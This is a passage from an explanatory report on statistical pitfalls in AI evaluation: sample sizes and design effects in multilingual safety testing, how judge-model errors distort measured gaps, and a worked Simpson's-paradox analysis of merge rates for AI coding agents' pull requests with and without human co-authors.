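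Differences between two very safe models are even harder to measure. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open-weight models on harmful requests in 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B both had average unsafe rates of 0.4% on the translated requests. If each model were tested on separate prompts, an evaluator would need about 11,700 independent prompts per model in each slice to distinguish a true rate of 0.4% from 0.2%. A zero rate in one slice is also weak evidence about the others. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe responses to the 200 original English requests, but its average unsafe rate on the translated versions was 13.7%.

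### Many responses from few prompts

Evaluators often get a larger sample by rewording each prompt or running it several times. Neuwinger and colleagues created up to 15 variants of each request in each language by rewording it and swapping in different details, such as the name of a drug. Testing only one set of details per wording would have missed about half of the wordings that sometimes drew an unsafe response.

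But 15 variants of one request give less information than 15 separate requests, because their results tend to be alike. The design effect measures this loss and equals 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variants per request and r is the correlation between their results. In a comparison of two models, r is the correlation between the per-variant differences in the models' results. If r were 0.3, the design effect for 15 variants would be 5.2, so 3,000 variants of 200 requests would give as much information as about 577 independent ones. Unlimited variants of the same 200 requests would raise that only to 667. To get a realistic standard error, an evaluator can resample whole requests, with all their variants, instead of single responses.

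Gaikwad's strongest statistical result comes from a test comparing English with the other five languages combined (p = 0.0013), but the test treated five translations of the same request as unrelated prompts. The paired comparison for Swahili avoids this problem and still supports a gap.

Even a small correlation between questions in the same group matters if the groups are large. Kotawala grouped 12,032 questions by subject, with about 859 in each. Two models ranked next to each other were 6.6 points apart, and without the grouping, 432 questions would have been enough to detect the gap. A correlation of 0.036 raised the requirement to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains, because much of the gap came from a few subjects. This correction is appropriate for predicting results on new subjects, but too strict for an evaluator who cares only about the subjects tested.

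### When the judge is wrong

Larger samples don't correct a judge's mistakes. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of truly unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and c its specificity, the share of truly safe responses that it labels safe. If a model's true unsafe rate in a slice is p, the judge will report

s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (1 − c) + (s + c − 1)p

If s and c are the same for both models, 1 − c cancels when we subtract the reported rates, so the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by s + c − 1. That factor is positive for any judge that does better than guessing, so the gap shrinks but keeps its sign. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, the factor is 0.65. The Swahili rates of 20% and 15% would become 23% and 19.75%, and the gap would fall from 5 points to 3.25.

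Judge error matters more when unsafe responses are rare. With the same judge, the measured English rates would be 11.95% for A and 11.3% for B instead of 3% and 2%, and most of the flagged responses would be safe. The gap would shrink to 0.65 points, and the estimate would be much noisier. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 38,000 prompts per model, ten times as many as with a perfect judge.

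Even if a judge's error rates within each slice are the same for both models, it can change which model appears safer overall when each model is safer in some slices. Each slice's gap is multiplied by that slice's own factor, so slices where the judge is poor count for less. In the masking example, if a quarter of requests are in Swahili, the new training method is 0.5 points less safe overall than the old one. With a judge whose factor is 0.9 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, it would appear 0.35 points safer. A judge's factor can differ this much between languages, as Qwen Guard's did between Korean and Swahili.

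If the judge's error rates differ between the models, the measured gap between them can have the wrong sign even within a single slice. Suppose the judge catches 80% of unsafe Swahili responses from either chatbot, but wrongly flags 5% of A's safe responses and 12% of B's. The measured unsafe rates would be 20% for A and 22.2% for B, although B's true rate is 5 points lower. In English, where the true gap is 1 point, a difference of about 0.8 points between the false-alarm rates would erase the measured gap.

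### Judges and humans in ten languages

The full report on the joint test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), gives the share of cases in which the judge model and the human annotators disagreed:

| Language | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
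| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The other four languages, including English, were at 5% or below. These figures can't be used to correct the unsafe rates, because they combine missed unsafe responses with false alarms and don't separate the two models. They may also include disagreements about whether a response was a refusal. The French chapter reports 97% agreement on whether responses were acceptable, and 8% disagreement about refusals on two of the three datasets.

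The most common disagreement was over responses that gave harmful content after a warning, which the judge often accepted. A judge with this weakness would favor a model that tends to add warnings over one that answers directly, even if both give the same information.

The two models' responses also differed in ways that could have affected the judge. When prompted in Cantonese, one model answered entirely in English half the time and the other only 3% of the time. In Farsi, one switched to English for 35% of prompts, while the other always answered in Farsi, though it sometimes mixed in words from other languages. The judge disagreed with humans more often in Farsi than in English, so within the Farsi slice it may have been more accurate for the model that switched, though the report doesn't test this. Human labels take priority over the judge's, which protects the report's acceptability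 rates from most of this bias, but most languages had few annotators and Farsi had only one.

Evaluators who can't afford to label every response can have people label a random sample from each model in each slice, without telling them which model wrote which response. The sample has to be large to settle a close comparison. With 100 safe responses from one model, a false-alarm rate of 5% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the English gap between the chatbots. A cheaper check is to rescore some responses with other judges. Neuwinger and colleagues rescored 5,000 responses with two judges from another model family, and their main findings kept the same direction. Agreement between judges is only partial reassurance, since the same opening warning may lead them all to misjudge a response.

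## A published reversal taken apart: human co-authors on AI agents' code

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found no published case of two safety methods in which one was safer overall and the other was safer in every slice. The search could easily have missed one, since a reversal can go unnoticed in an appendix table. The full reversals built earlier from real safety scores (Llama 3 8B against Kimi K2, and GPT-4o against gpt-oss-120b) appear only when a reader compares figures that the publishers never meant to be compared. Reversals between safety methods are probably rare because researchers who propose a method normally test it and its rivals on the same prompts.

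The best-documented related case concerns whether software projects accept code written by AI agents, which is different from safety but involves the same arithmetic. An agent such as OpenAI's Codex or GitHub Copilot submits its change as a pull request, which the project then merges into its code or closes. People choose which agent to use for each job in each project, so the agents' mixes of work differ a great deal.

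### Five agents and their co-authors

In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI agents' pull requests do better when a human has helped. They used 33,596 pull requests that five agents submitted to GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of changes, and a commit's message can end with a line crediting a co-author. They counted a request as co-authored if at least one of its commits had such a line.

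Projects merged 53.8% of the co-authored requests and 79.8% of the others, so human help seems to lower the chance of acceptance by 26 points. Within most of the agents, the gap goes the other way:

| Agent | Requests | Co-authored | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
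| Devin | 4,827 | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |
| All | 33,596 | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% | −26.0 |

The contradiction comes from Codex, which submitted about 94% of the requests without a co-author. Projects merged most of those. Copilot and Devin submitted about 84% of the co-authored requests, and projects merged only around half of them. The bottom row therefore mostly compares Codex with Copilot and Devin, and has little to do with co-authors.

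### Is it Simpson's paradox?

Yu and colleagues call this a "textbook Simpson's Paradox". Their working definition requires a negative gap overall and a positive gap for a majority of the agents. The co-author data show masking combined with a very large difference in mix. They don't meet the stricter and more common definition, which Yuan and colleagues use, because Codex, with 65% of the requests, has a negative gap like the aggregate.

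Leaving Codex out doesn't produce a full reversal either. The counts for the other four agents imply that projects merged about 53% of their co-authored pull requests and 33% of the rest, so the aggregate agrees with all four slices. Including Codex makes the aggregate contradict those four, but the reversal is incomplete because Codex's own slice doesn't contradict the aggregate.

The count of four agents against one also overstates the evidence. Only the gaps for Copilot and Devin are statistically significant. The intervals for the other three, including Codex, contain zero.

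Other machine-learning researchers use the name "Simpson's paradox" as loosely as Paraschou and colleagues did. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) applies it to tests that score a new recommendation system on feedback collected by an old one. Users mostly rate what the old system showed them, so a new system that favors the same items looks better than it is. Trends that held in most of the data disappeared or reversed once the researchers added a very small minority of heavily promoted items.

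Using the name loosely matters more because the remedies differ. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), which presents an algorithm for finding such reversals, distinguishes two causes. In one, a confounder is unevenly distributed and the subgroups all show the same direction of effect. In the other, the effect differs between subgroups and some match the aggregate, so the answer can depend on the target mix of subgroups, as it does here.

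### The answer changes with the target mix

Yu and colleagues' counts are enough to standardize the merge rates, although the paper doesn't do so. The rates below are new calculations from those counts. Each row applies one mix of agents to both kinds of request:

| Target mix of agents | Codex's share | Merged, with co-author | Merged, without | Co-author effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authored requests | 2.5% | 53.8% | 22.0% | +32 points |
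| Equal weights | 20% | 61.5% | 45.6% | +16 points |
| All requests | 65% | 69.6% | 61.2% | +8 points |
| Requests without a co-author | 94% | 77.1% | 79.8% | −3 points |

The sign of the effect depends on the target mix of agents because the gap is slightly negative for Codex and strongly positive for Copilot and Devin. If the other four agents keep their present proportions relative to one another, the effect turns negative once Codex makes up more than about 88% of the requests.

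If co-authors caused the gaps, the top row would measure how much the requests that now have co-authors benefit from them. The bottom row would estimate the effect of adding co-authors to the requests that now lack them, nearly all of which come from Codex. The bottom row is therefore more useful to a project deciding whether to require co-authors everywhere, and the top row to someone asking whether existing human help was worthwhile.

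The −3 is weak evidence, however, because 94% of the weight in that row falls on the roughly 266 Codex requests that had a co-author. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from about −7.5 to +2 points. The interval should be wider, since requests to the same project tend to have the same outcome.

On every mix in the table, the difference between agents accounts for most of the original 26-point gap. Even on the mix least favorable to co-authors, only about 3 points remain.

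### The same project and the same number of commits

The two kinds of request differ in more than which agent wrote them. Projects also differ in how readily they accept agents' work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' attempts to speed up software. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent requests accepted 33% of these changes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, compared agents' requests with human ones in the same 280 repositories (a repository holds a project's code). The variance between repositories in how often they reject requests was about 2.4 times as large for agents as for humans. If people tend to co-author in projects that readily accept agents' work, the higher acceptance rate of those projects will look like an effect of the co-author, even in a comparison within one agent.

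Yu and colleagues therefore compared co-authored requests with others by the same agent in the same repository. Both kinds appeared in 391 combinations of agent and repository, which had 12,301 requests in total. Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6 (p = 0.73), so nearly all of it had come from differences between projects or from the change in sample. The gaps were 2.5 points for Codex, 2.1 for Cursor and 7.4 for Claude Code, and none was significant.

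Codex's gap has changed sign here, so all five agents' gaps now run opposite to the pooled result. But four of the five can't be distinguished from zero, so the evidence is too weak to call this a full reversal.

Copilot's gap remained large, at 36.2 points (p < 0.001), and barely changed when the researchers left out the three repositories with the most Copilot requests. But more than half of Copilot's 528 requests without a co-author had "WIP" (work in progress) in the title, and the median one had a single commit, compared with four for co-authored requests. Many of them were unfinished drafts, which a project would have had no reason to merge.

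Adjusting for the number of commits reduced Copilot's gap to 24.4 points. When Yu and colleagues kept only requests with at least two commits, the gap was 4.8 points (p = 0.59), and no agent had a clear co-author effect.

The "no clear effect" result is compatible with a substantial benefit or some harm, because the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −13 to +22 points. Only 38 of Copilot's requests without a co-author had more than one commit, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, the comparison had 80% power only for a true effect of about 22 points or more.

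The last two steps may also remove too much. An agent's identity and the repository are fixed before any human helps, but the number of commits is not. Suppose a developer finishes one of Copilot's drafts by adding three commits, and the project then merges it. The extra commits are part of how the help worked, so they are a mediator, and holding them constant hides some of the benefit. But the number of commits can also affect the label, because a request with ten commits has ten chances to include a co-author line, and that is a reason to adjust for it. Since both processes are possible, Copilot's 36.2 points may be too high and its 4.8 too low, and slicing these records further will not reveal the true figure.

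Acceptance and co-authorship may also share an unrecorded cause. Developers may, for example, put effort only into requests that already look promising. Yu and colleagues say a randomized experiment would be needed to identify the effect.

Slicing by agent exposed a misleading aggregate and produced two large, highly significant gaps, but one of them almost vanished at the next step of the analysis. That is the most useful part of this case for safety comparisons. An evaluator who finds that a safety method wins within every language should also ask what else differs between the test sets before treating that result as the true one.

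### What counted as human help

Codex and Claude Code often credited an AI in their co-author lines, a problem that no choice of slices can fix. For Copilot, Cursor and Devin, at least 99% of those lines gave a human's email address. When Yu and colleagues counted only human co-authors, Copilot's gap within repositories hardly changed (36.1 points). Claude Code's overall gap rose from 5.1 points to 33.8, but the 33.8 figure is based on 47 requests and doesn't control for the repository.

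A missing co-author line doesn't show that an agent worked alone, either. Nachuma and Zibran (2026) note in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* that the dataset doesn't distinguish pull requests an agent made autonomously from those a human asked it to make. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, according to Russo, while Copilot and Devin use their own accounts.

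Yu and colleagues tried a second measure, based on who wrote each commit and who applied it to the code. Projects merged 82.0% of requests where humans did both, 64.3% where a bot wrote the commit and a human applied it, and 47.6% where bots did both. So the merge rate for "autonomous" requests is 79.8% by the first measure and 47.6% by the second. Judging by the group sizes, this is probably because most of Codex's requests count as autonomous by the first measure and as human by the second, while many of Copilot's and Devin's do the opposite.

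The second pattern is more robust than the first in that it held within each agent that had enough data and at every number of commits, with gaps of 25 to 49 points. But Yu and colleagues don't report a comparison within repositories for this measure, and Devin's gap of similar size disappeared in such a comparison.

### Agents compared by type of task

Researchers have also used the same collection of requests to rank the agents, and the type of work each agent gets is an obvious possible confounder. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) sorted 7,156 of the requests by task. Projects accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. The agents' mixes of tasks differed sharply. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of Copilot's requests and 22.3% of Claude Code's, while new features made up 29.2% of Copilot's and 52.5% of Claude Code's.

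No agent came first in every type of task. Codex had the highest acceptance rate overall (77.9%) and led on bug fixes, but Claude Code led on documentation and new features, and Cursor led on tests. Some of these leads rest on very few requests. Claude Code's 92.3% on documentation comes from only about 13. Of 64 comparisons between two agents on one type of task, six were significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and none of the six favored Claude Code.

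*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) gives the same breakdown for nearly all of the 33,596 requests. Codex led in eight of ten task types. It trailed Claude Code on build configuration, where projects merged 7 of Claude Code's 8 requests, and Cursor on automated checks, where they merged 15 of Cursor's 16.

These figures also show that the mix of tasks doesn't explain Codex's large lead over Copilot, 82.6% to 43.0%. Codex would still have a merge rate of about 83% with Copilot's mix of tasks, because projects accepted its bug fixes and its new features at almost the same rate.

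The two studies disagree most about tests:

| Share merged | Nearly all requests | Pinna and colleagues' selection |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, all tasks | 82.6% | 77.9% |
| Devin, all tasks | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| Codex, tests | 84% | 59.6% |
| Devin, tests | 50% | 64.7% |

Pinna and colleagues kept only closed requests to projects with certain licenses. To be sure that somebody had evaluated the work, they also required a review or comment from someone other than the request's creator. These filters left 47% of Devin's requests but only 9% of Codex's. The comment rule is the most likely reason Codex lost so many, since Rahman and colleagues found that 98.2% of its requests drew no review comments.

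Whether a request draws a comment depends partly on what the agent submitted, so keeping only requests with comments creates a response-defined slice. A project that likes a change may merge it at once, and more than half of the merged agent requests in Russo's data went through within six minutes. Dropping requests without comments removes many of these quick successes, and far more of them for Codex than for Devin. Devin leads on tests among the requests that people discussed, which is a poor reason to choose it for writing tests.
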